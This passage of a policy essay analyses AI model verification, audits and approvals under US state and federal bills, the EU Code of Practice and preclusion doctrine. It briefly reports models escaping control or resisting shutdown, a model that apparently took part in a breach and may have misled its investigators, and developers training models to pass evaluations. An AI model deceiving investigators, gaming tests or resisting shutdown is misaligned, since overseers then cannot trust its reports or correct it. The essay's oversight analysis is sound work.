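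McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption would protect only developers, and an injured person could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. That made it much easier to overcome than the defense, and the committee passed the bill 10 to 0. The presumption was later dropped too. In January, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analyzed a version that would have set up a state commission on AI standards, but later amendments removed the commission. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on September 9, 2026, along with another that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

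### What verification now does in California

In a lawsuit claiming that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The sentence gives a developer no immunity or defense. The court does not presume that the developer was careful, and the burden of proof stays where it was. A jury may hear about the audit and give it a lot of weight or none. The sentence also doesn't favor developers. It refers to any audit that somebody has performed, whatever the result, so an injured person could use one to show that an auditor found the fault and the developer released the model anyway.

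The audit may also have little to do with the model. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, which CalMatters also records, would have had auditors check whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. The sentence on lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so a court might read it more broadly. But a narrower audit would be decent evidence that a company follows its own procedures, and it would do little to show that the company's model won't help somebody grow a virus.

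Developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization, and the state does not endorse the models these organizations examine. Failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on January 1. The agency in charge then has until January 1, 2028 to develop the criteria, so auditors may have no standard to follow for most of 2027.

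If the consumer lawyers were right about what courts could already do, the sentence does little more than end arguments over whether an audit is relevant. It is weaker than the middle position because it does not make the audit the court's starting point.

### The Ohio and Minnesota presumptions

Two other states have bills that would give verification much more force. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, would have the attorney general license verifiers for particular risks. A court would presume that the defendant was not liable if a licensed verifier had verified the model for the risk that caused the injury. Verification against cyberattacks would therefore not protect a developer whose model had helped to make a biological weapon. This is an improvement on California's 2025 drafts, in which any certificate covered any injury.

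The Ohio presumption would be very hard to rebut. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, which is more than civil claims usually require, that the defendant did at least one of six things and that this caused the injury:

- acted intentionally, willfully or recklessly;
- obtained the verification through false statements or omissions;
- failed to keep to what it had told the verifier;
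- failed to meet a condition of the verification;
- kept newly identified risks, or other required information, from the verifier;
- failed to make a correction that the verifier had prescribed.

The list includes neither ordinary carelessness nor a mistake by the verifier. Suppose a research group proves that a verified model was dangerous from the day of its release and that the verifier missed the danger. The injured person still loses unless the developer also misbehaved in one of the six ways, because only evidence about the developer's conduct can overturn the presumption. Outside research would still have some use, because a developer that learned of the group's finding and didn't tell the verifier could lose its protection from then on.

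The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced in March, has the same conditions for the presumption, including a match between the verified risk and the injury. It does not specify what would rebut the presumption or how strong the evidence must be. A judge would have to decide whether proof of ordinary carelessness was enough. If it was, the presumption would be close to the one McNerney accepted in April 2025; otherwise, the bill might protect developers as thoroughly as Ohio's.

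### Findings that can lapse

A favorable finding should count for less as the model changes and people learn more about it. Sections 5 and 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act show how a statute might do this. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months on whether catastrophic risk was acceptably low.

If the verifier concludes between reports that its favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to notify the developer and the Commerce Department. The developer then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has seven more to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

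The seven days start only when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier that avoided looking for problems would never have to report. The bill discourages this through its licensing rules. The department must revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified turn out to be unacceptably risky. The exception is when the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so a verifier that corrects itself has a good chance of keeping its license. The department could also order a new assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The bill would let a different verifier do this work but does not require it. Requiring it would be better, because a firm that repeats its own tests tends to repeat its mistakes.

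Under the bill, some people who rely on a finding might not hear that it had been withdrawn. Developers would have to publish the regular reports, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving them, but they would not have to publish the seven-day reports, which go to the department, the developer and any state attorney general who has asked for them. A foreign institute could therefore rely for months on a published finding that the verifier had already withdrawn. Publishing at least the fact of the withdrawal would solve this problem.

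Withdrawing a finding would also not take the model off the market. Under section 5, the developer must describe its response, although the department's regulations could also require corrective action. Only an emergency order under section 8 would suspend or restrict the model, and the secretary must first conclude that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could therefore lose its favorable finding and stay on sale if the danger was serious but not imminent.

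### Whether a presumption becomes a shield

Critics of the middle position doubt that a rebuttable presumption would stay moderate in practice. The Ohio bill supports their doubt, since its presumption is called rebuttable but gives a merely careless developer something close to immunity. Even a weaker presumption would be hard for an injured person to rebut, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it tested its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee added that no certification process can identify every risk of a complex system in advance, which is a reason to keep the ordinary duty of care in force after certification.

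Good drafting can address much of this. A legislature can limit the presumption to the risks and the version that the reviewer examined, let ordinary evidence rebut it, and deny it to any developer that does not disclose the full assessment to the other side. Drafting will do less to stop people from deferring to an approval out of habit. Official approval may sway jurors whatever the judge tells them, and a busy foreign regulator may stop asking questions.

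### Whether certifiers would compete on leniency

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also warned of a race to the bottom, because verifiers that compete for developers' business have a reason to lower their standards. California's enacted law forbids designated verifiers from accepting payment that depends on their results, but a developer that dislikes a strict report can hire another firm the next year. The FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which must again be proven by clear and convincing evidence.

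Supporters of this approach can point to the threat of losing a license. In Ohio and Minnesota, a verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, unless the state gave it a chance to fix the problem. That penalty is severe, but it applies only after the harm has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act, government auditors would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were really independent of the AI industry. It would be more direct for the government to choose the verifier and bill the developer, but none of these texts requires that.

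Leniency is also most profitable when every certificate carries the same weight in court. Under a fixed presumption like Ohio's, a developer gets the same protection from the most lenient licensed verifier as from the strictest, and will probably hire the cheaper one. If the weight depends on how thorough the work was, as in *Skidmore*, a lenient certificate protects the developer less, so it has some reason to pay for a strict one. But the developer then can't know in advance how much protection it will get, and under a voluntary scheme like California's it may decide not to seek verification. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem for the largest developers by making verification compulsory, so it does not need to offer them protection from lawsuits as an incentive.

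## The case for independent assessment whatever the regulator decides

Supporters of the third position would have an auditor examine an approved model exactly as it would any other, rather than start from the approval as a judge or auditor does on the middle position. The developer would owe the auditor the same access, and a bad finding would have the same consequences. If officials refused approval and kept a model off the market, outsiders could still test it and report that the officials were wrong.

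OpenAI accepts part of this. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but companies could share them with outside evaluators before or during that review. The blueprint, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces with comments, calls for "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". But CAISI could not block a release under this plan, so OpenAI would have no formal approval to cite against later critics.

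### Risks that the authority did not examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, divide the risks that an audit should cover into four groups:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- behavior that nobody intended, including a model that escapes human control;
- theft of models or data, or tampering with them;
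- harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence and self-harm.

The American framework measures cyber capability, which is one part of the first group. Gottheimer's bill would add chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but a model could still pass that wider review without anyone checking whether it resists being shut down or encourages a depressed teenager to hurt himself.

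The timing of an official review also limits what it covers. A developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. The July breach of Hugging Face supports their view, because it involved an unreleased model and a review timed to the release would have come too late.

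### Changes after release

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model and the software around it and people put it to new uses. This applies equally to independent and official findings. It is a reason to repeat assessments, which a well-funded authority could do itself.

They propose that auditors examine slow-moving things such as a company's safety culture at fixed intervals, carry out a further review after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest changes automatically. Each finding would include its assumptions and lapse once an important one failed. That is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, under which a favorable finding stands until the verifier concludes that it no longer holds. At the end of 2025, outside assessments were still one-off, and companies often updated their systems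 without letting the assessors back in.

### Staff, politics and secrecy

UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, so the difference is only weak evidence about the quality of its tests.

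The evidence of political pressure is stronger. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Transformer also reports that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models and to delay and then allow GPT-5.6, and that advisers and business leaders with access to the president had more influence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. An outsider cannot tell whether a decision to allow a release followed from the tests or from an argument among the president's advisers, although none of this evidence shows that a CAISI test was wrong.

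An authority can also become too close to the companies it oversees, which political scientists call capture. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The Institute for Security and Technology worries more specifically that if CAISI develops its test methods together with the companies, as OpenAI proposes, the methods could reflect the industry's preferences but carry the government's endorsement. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since most of the expertise is inside the companies, but CAISI could publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over them.

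A single NSA official both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. These centers depend on the Defense Department, however, so they would be better placed to correct a technical error than to resist political pressure.

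The secrecy of the American framework makes all of these problems harder to detect. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends this, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe and that the process is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it has good reason to keep private. That may well be right, but a review meant mainly to gather intelligence is a poor substitute for a safety assessment.

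### What an auditor can see

An auditor, unlike someone running a capability test, can read internal records, interview staff and compare what a company does with what it has promised. For example, a developer's published safety framework might forbid employees to use a new model until the security team has protected its weights. Prompting the model won't show whether the team finished before employees started using it, but an auditor with the right documents could find out in an afternoon.

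Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the first level, the highest anyone reaches today, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and assesses the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any material deception by the company.

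METR has come closest to this kind of independent assessment in practice. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review confidential evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside the companies. Even a broad pre-release test of the public product would miss most of this evidence.

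The design of California's SB 53 also supports the case for auditing. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to check what they say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended this approach under the same slogan. The checking is less developed than the rest, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and assessment.

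On November 18, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would go much further. If adopted, they would have the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### The EU's rules on external evaluation

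The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already has rules that keep outside evaluation separate from official review. The code is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test its model, as well as testing it itself. The tests cover risks that include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The evaluators must get enough time and adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days in most cases. The developer may not store or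 analyze the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and train the model to pass.

There are two exceptions. Under the first, a developer does not need external evaluators for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. The older model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on tests of general or dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A model that advances the frontier will rarely qualify, so the exception should mostly apply to smaller and cheaper models. The exception is weak because the developer makes the comparison itself, possibly with an older model that no outsider evaluated.

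The other exception applies when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but may still release the model.

Neither exception depends on a regulator's approval. A developer that follows the Code still needs external evaluators in Europe, even if it has an American clearance or the AI Office has never questioned its earlier models. The answers to the office's first requests for information should show how often developers have relied on the exceptions.

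Outsiders can also set off an official investigation. The EU's scientific panel, which has had 60 members since June, can issue an alert about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert activates the Commission's investigative powers, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting a year later, it requires any frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. This requirement depends on the company's revenue, so it applies whatever a federal agency has decided about the company's models.

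According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the developer's published safety framework must cover internal governance, cybersecurity and the risks of using frontier models inside the company. The audit can therefore reach things that a review of a finished model would miss. But the company writes the framework, and one that promises little is easy to follow. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would matter little to a company of this size.

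Advocates also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but neither law kept the provision, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would displace the Illinois audit provision, at least on the sponsors' reading, though Trahan's later outline would leave stricter state laws in place.

### Protecting researchers

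These rules do little for the university group in the opening example, which nobody has hired. The group has only an ordinary account, and the terms for these commonly forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards. The developer could close the account or threaten to sue over the work that uncovered the fault.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", rules that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practice. They address the recommendation to both lawmakers and developers, which makes sense because legislatures can block lawsuits and developers can promise not to ban researchers' accounts. They also want to avoid a gap in liability. For example, somebody who published a working recipe for a virus should not escape responsibility by calling it research.

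This was still a proposal in January 2026, and the auditing laws passed since then mainly concern professional auditors. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state to register first. The term refers only to compliance audits, so a researcher typing prompts into a public chatbot should not have to register.

Outside assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining employees will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

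### Assessors who depend on the developer

The most damaging objection to this position is that private assessors are not really independent. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

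METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much an independent assessor can depend on the developer. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and the investigators used one of them to read more than 70,000 messages between agents. TNW reported that a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and that the investigators could not rule out that the model they used had misled them.

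Supporters of outside assessment have several replies. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as in-house safety staff and leave them full editorial control. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work and from taking on work where a financial interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

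A common pool of funding would mean assessors didn't depend on developers for money, but the evaluators in Bauer-Kahan's account were worried that developers wouldn't let them back in. To address that, a law would have to require developers to admit assessors chosen by someone else. The Illinois law requires developers to admit an auditor, but has them hire the auditor themselves. Giving assessors editorial control over their reports has limits too. The four companies in METR's report could not edit it, but they decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose, and readers cannot know what they held back.

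Government testers have a version of the same problem, since CAISI and UK AISI also rely on developers' consent for early access.

### Too few assessors and immature methods

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government might do better to assess frontier developers directly than to build a private profession from nothing, since certified assessors are still lacking and there are only about five developers to examine. Good testing is also expensive. One evaluator told Axios that properly testing whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

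Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that private auditors under public supervision would spread power over AI more widely. A counterexample to the first point is UK AISI, which has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second point is harder to answer because even a well-staffed institute is part of the government.

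The shortage is a good reason to phase in compulsory audits, as Illinois is doing. In California, a September executive order set a May 2027 deadline for the state's criteria for verification organizations, earlier than the January 2028 deadline in the statute.

Critics are right that the methods are immature. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said of the Hugging Face investigation that the field was using "unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for a lack of human time. Brundage and colleagues concede that many benchmarks are poor and that the results of adversarial testing depend on the tester's skill. But much of an audit needs no new methods. An auditor can use techniques that accountants would recognize to establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised, or whether an executive overruled the safety team.

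Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says companies that undergo an assessment only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right, since a higher legal minimum would require even these companies to do more.

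Some testing methods are improving in ways that partly address the worry about leaks from outside testing. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent trial in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the weights. But AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score, so a customer or a foreign regulator still has nothing to compare with an official approval.

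## What a binding court ruling closes off and for whom

Courts have worked out who must accept a judgment, on which questions, and when to reopen it. Within those limits, they regularly refuse to hear the same dispute twice, even when the loser insists that the first judge was wrong, and most people accept this. A developer might cite this practice to argue that a regulator's approval should also end disputes about its model.

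### Why courts make judgments final

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), four black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina asked the federal courts to review their convictions. Justice Robert Jackson, who disliked federal judges retrying state cases, pointed out that courts reverse some of the decisions they review. These reversals show that the judges have different outlooks, but don't prove that the reviewing court is right. "We are infallible only because we are final," he wrote of the Supreme Court, and he thought a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse many of its reversals.

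On this view, a court's ruling is final because litigation has to end at some point. A regulator's approval could likewise be final for good practical reasons and still be wrong about whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

Finality was harsh for two of the prisoners, whose lawyers delivered the appeal papers a day late. North Carolina's highest court refused to hear the appeal, although it could have chosen to, and the Supreme Court held that this kept the prisoners out of federal court too. About 47% of the county's residents were black, but at most 185 of the 10,000 names in its jury box belonged to black people, and no appellate court ever considered whether that was lawful. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, found it odd that the Court would give a second review to prisoners who had already had one but refuse any review to those who had had none.

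Black's objection applies equally to a model that Gottheimer's bill allows to be released because the NSA missed its deadline. Treating a decision as final is much easier to defend when someone has examined the question.

### Claim preclusion and issue preclusion

American law limits relitigation through two rules, claim preclusion and issue preclusion. Claim preclusion prevents a party that has had a final judgment on a claim from bringing the same claim again, even with arguments it left out the first time. Under issue preclusion, a party cannot contest a question again once a court has decided it, even in a lawsuit about something else.

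Suppose a clinic sues an AI developer for breach of contract, saying that the developer's model deleted its patient records. The court finds that a clinic employee deleted them, and the clinic loses. Claim preclusion stops the clinic from suing the developer again over the same loss, this time for negligence. A year later the developer sues the clinic over an unpaid bill for other work, and the clinic replies that it should pay less because the model deleted its records. Issue preclusion stops the clinic from arguing again that the model deleted them.

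A court applies issue preclusion only if four conditions hold:

- The issue is the same in both cases.
- The parties actually contested it, and the first court decided it.
- The first court needed to decide it to reach its judgment.
- The party that would have to accept the result had a full and fair opportunity to be heard.

If the clinic had failed to appear and lost by default, it could generally still dispute who deleted the records, because nobody had contested the point. If the judge had remarked in passing that the model was well designed, the clinic could dispute that too, because she didn't need to decide that question.

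The Supreme Court has justified these rules on the grounds that they spare people the expense of repeated lawsuits, save the courts' time, and let everyone rely on a judgment without fearing that another court will contradict it. In *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015), the Court added that a party that loses before one tribunal would otherwise shop around for another. These are all reasons to limit what a party can do after its hearing, but they apply less obviously to people who have not had one.

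### People who were not parties

A judgment generally binds only those who took part in the case. The leading modern decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008). Greg Herrick asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for technical documents to help him restore his Fairchild F-45, a 1930s airplane. The FAA refused because it regarded the documents as trade secrets. Herrick sued under the Freedom of Information Act and lost. Less than a month later, his friend Brent Taylor asked for the same documents, and when the FAA didn't respond, Taylor sued with the help of Herrick's lawyer.

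The lower courts dismissed Taylor's case because they thought Herrick had been his "virtual representative". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A party adequately represents an absent person only if their interests match and either the party understood that it was acting for that person or the court hearing the party's case took care to protect them. The absent person may also need to have had notice of that case. Herrick had sued for himself, and nothing showed that Taylor had known about it.

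The Court listed six situations in which a judgment can still bind somebody who was not a party:

- She agreed to accept the result.
- She has a particular legal relationship with a party, for example because she bought his property.
- A party adequately represented her, as in a properly run class action.
- She controlled the first lawsuit without being named in it.
- She is suing on behalf of somebody who has already lost.
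- A special statute, such as bankruptcy law, rules out further suits and is otherwise fair to the people it affects.

Some of these could matter for AI models. If a developer gave early access only to institutes that promised to accept the government's findings, an institute that signed would have given up its right to reach a different verdict. A developer that failed a review could not fairly get a second one by having a subsidiary apply. But the university group in the opening example has signed nothing, controls nobody and represents only itself.

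Taylor eventually won. *Precedent and Preclusion* (Trammell, 2018) notes that the second court could consider whether the documents were secret and commercially valuable, questions that Herrick had failed to raise. One lawsuit is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a second examination can succeed by covering a question that the first left out.

### Using a company's loss against it

A company that has already argued its case in court and lost is in a much weaker position than Taylor was. In *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979), shareholders sued a company over a misleading statement about a merger. Before their case went to trial, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, sued the company over the same statement and won after a four-day trial without a jury.

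The Supreme Court let the shareholders rely on the SEC's victory, so the company could not argue again that its statement had been accurate. The shareholders still had to prove that the statement had injured them and by how much. If the company had beaten the SEC, the shareholders could have argued that the statement was inaccurate, because they had not yet had a chance to be heard.

The Court recognized that this encourages people to stay out of the first lawsuit and wait for someone else to win it. It therefore told trial judges not to allow the tactic where the plaintiff could easily have joined the earlier case or where the result would be unfair to the defendant. It might be unfair, for example, if the first case was over so little money that the defendant had no reason to fight hard, or if the defendant could not call witnesses there.

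Conflicting judgments are another reason for caution. The Court cited law professor Brainerd Currie's example of a railroad collision that injures 50 passengers, who all sue separately. The railroad wins the first 25 cases and loses the 26th. Currie argued that passengers 27 to 50 should not then win automatically.

Testing an AI model differs from Currie's railroad example. The jury in the 26th case probably heard much the same evidence as the other juries and disagreed with them. If 25 testers find no way around a model's safeguards and the 26th finds a prompt that works, the results don't conflict, and the 27th tester can check the finding by entering the same prompt.

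*Parklane* also suggests that a refusal could have more legal force than an approval. Suppose the NSA held a proper hearing and found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the developer released it abroad anyway and somebody was hurt, the victims might be able to hold the developer to that finding. An approval would not bind the victims. This asymmetry is fair to them, but it would give the developer a reason to contest every bad result during the review and perhaps to disclose fewer of its own. An authority that wants developers to be candid might prefer an informal review whose findings bind nobody.

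### When an agency's decision can bind a court

A decision can be preclusive even if no judge made it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986), the university planned to dismiss a black employee, who said the real reason was his race. A university administrator held a hearing that ran on and off for more than five months, with over 100 witnesses and 5,000 pages of transcript, and found that the charges against the employee were not racially motivated.

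The Supreme Court held that such a finding can bind a federal court if the agency was "acting in a judicial capacity", the disputed facts were properly before it, and the parties had an adequate opportunity to contest them. The federal court then had to give the finding the same force Tennessee's courts would give it. The man who presided worked for one of the parties, which is a little uncomfortable, and designers of an AI authority should not copy that arrangement.

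The employee could still pursue the claim under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Congress had told the federal commission that handles such complaints to give state findings "substantial weight", and the Court reasoned that this instruction would make little sense if the findings were binding. Congress had in effect chosen the middle position for those findings.

The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly about age discrimination in *Astoria Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Solimino* (1991). It said the presumption that agency findings are binding is lenient, depends on context, and gives way to the statute's purpose. In the age discrimination law, Congress assumed that a federal court might consider a case after a state agency had done so, which would be an empty formality if the agency's finding controlled the result. Since the FRONTIER Act would let the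 Commerce Department order a new assessment to check an old one, a court following *Astoria* would have good reason to think that Congress did not want the old one to be conclusive.

In *B&B Hardware*, B&B sold metal fasteners to the aerospace industry under the name SEALTIGHT and objected when Hargis tried to register SEALTITE for construction screws. The Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, part of the patent office, decided that customers were likely to confuse the names, and Hargis did not appeal. In a separate lawsuit over Hargis's use of the name, a jury then found no likelihood of confusion.

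The Supreme Court held that the board's decision could bind Hargis if the case met the usual conditions for issue preclusion. The board's procedures mattered a great deal. Both sides could demand documents, question witnesses under oath and ask for oral argument, and the loser could have had a federal judge decide the registration afresh. The decision also had to concern the same use of the name as the lawsuit. The board considered only the uses listed in Hargis's application, so if Hargis had sold its screws in a materially different way, the board would have decided a different question. Justice Ginsburg emphasized in a concurring opinion that preclusion would not apply to a great many of the board's decisions, according to *Supreme Court Holds TTAB Decision Can Have Issue Preclusion Effect* (2015).

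### The English rule on earlier findings

English courts have been more suspicious of other people's conclusions. *Hollington v. F. Hewthorn and Company, Limited, and Another* (1943) arose from a collision between two cars, after which a criminal court convicted one of the drivers of careless driving. When the other side sued for negligence, the Court of Appeal refused to admit the conviction even as evidence. The judges regarded it as the criminal court's opinion, which was irrelevant because the civil court had to form its own. They also worried that it could be hard to tell exactly what conduct a conviction was for.

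Parliament reversed the rule for criminal convictions in 1968, but it still covers findings from earlier civil cases, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *High Court decisions on admissibility of opinion evidence* (2013). Courts have also used it to exclude the report of an official inquiry into the collapse of the bank BCCI. *A reminder of the limits of earlier factual findings in subsequent proceedings* (Curtis, 2026) describes a recent High Court case in which the judge refused to consider an employment tribunal's findings. The rule applies however distinguished the first decision-maker was and however thoroughly it investigated.

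If an English court applied this rule to an AI approval, it would not let a judge or jury hear that the authority had approved the model. That would be even stricter than the third position, which lets outsiders consider what the authority found. It seems excessive, since a judge who can decide a negligence case can presumably hear a regulator's conclusion without giving it too much weight.

English judges have also questioned the *Hollington* rule. In 2014, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash of a small plane, the Court of Appeal called the rule "controversial for years" and allowed the trial judge to see the official air accident report, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2014). The court found it hard to justify hiding a report that was "authoritative, independent, prompt and detailed" and that anybody could read. A digest of later cases, *Hollington v F Hewthorne and Co Limited*,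 lists a 2008 decision that let the government use a financial regulator's findings when it asked a court to disqualify a company director.

The accident investigators were experts reporting what they had found, while the 1943 conviction was a verdict with little explanation. An AI authority can produce either kind of document. A record of the prompts it tried and the model's answers would help a judge a great deal, but a bare statement that the model had passed would be closer to the conviction.

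English courts can also stop a case as an abuse of process when a party indirectly attacks an earlier decision, but only if relitigation would be manifestly unfair or bring justice into disrepute, according to CaseMine's summary of a later appeal. The principle comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Hunter v Chief Constable of the West Midlands Police and Others*. Men convicted of the 1974 Birmingham pub bombings had sued the police, alleging that officers beat them in custody. The House of Lords stopped the lawsuit in 1981 because a criminal court had already rejected the allegation. Ten years later the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of all six men. The 1981 ruling may have been sensible given what the judges knew, but it helped keep the wrongful convictions in place.

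### How a model approval measures up

Even a compulsory approval like the one in Gottheimer's bill would meet few of the conditions for preclusion against an outside assessor. The current American review would meet even fewer, because it rests on an executive order, and the Supreme Court's presumption about agencies covers cases where Congress has authorized an agency to resolve disputes.

The customer in the opening example wants to know whether the developer took reasonable care, and the foreign institute wants to know about viruses. Both issues differ from whether a model crosses a threshold of cyber capability. Even an approval that covered viruses might concern a different use of the model. In *B&B Hardware*, a new way of selling the screws could have raised a new issue, and giving a chatbot control of laboratory equipment is at least as big a change.

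How much weight a decision deserves depends partly on whether anybody contested it. The trademark board heard from two companies that each wanted to win. In a review before release, the developer wants an approval and nobody has the job of arguing for a refusal. The officials may be skeptical, but that is no substitute for an opponent who has spent months looking for weak points. An authority's decisions would deserve more respect if it paid a team to make the best case against release.

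A regulator's silence about a model does not imply approval, and neither does the Supreme Court's refusal to hear an appeal. The Court had declined to hear earlier appeals from some of the prisoners in *Brown v. Allen*, and a lower court had treated this almost as approval of their convictions. The Supreme Court held that it was not. The Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen* explains that the Court hears few cases and might reject one for lack of a major constitutional question, even if most of the justices thought the state courts had been wrong.

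A finding should bind others only if the authority needed to make it to reach its decision. If the NSA clears a model on cyberattacks and mentions that it also seemed safe on biology, the remark about biology should not bind anyone. An outsider can make that distinction only if the authority publishes its reasons. The judges in *Hollington* had the same difficulty because they could not tell from a conviction for careless driving exactly what the driver had done wrong.

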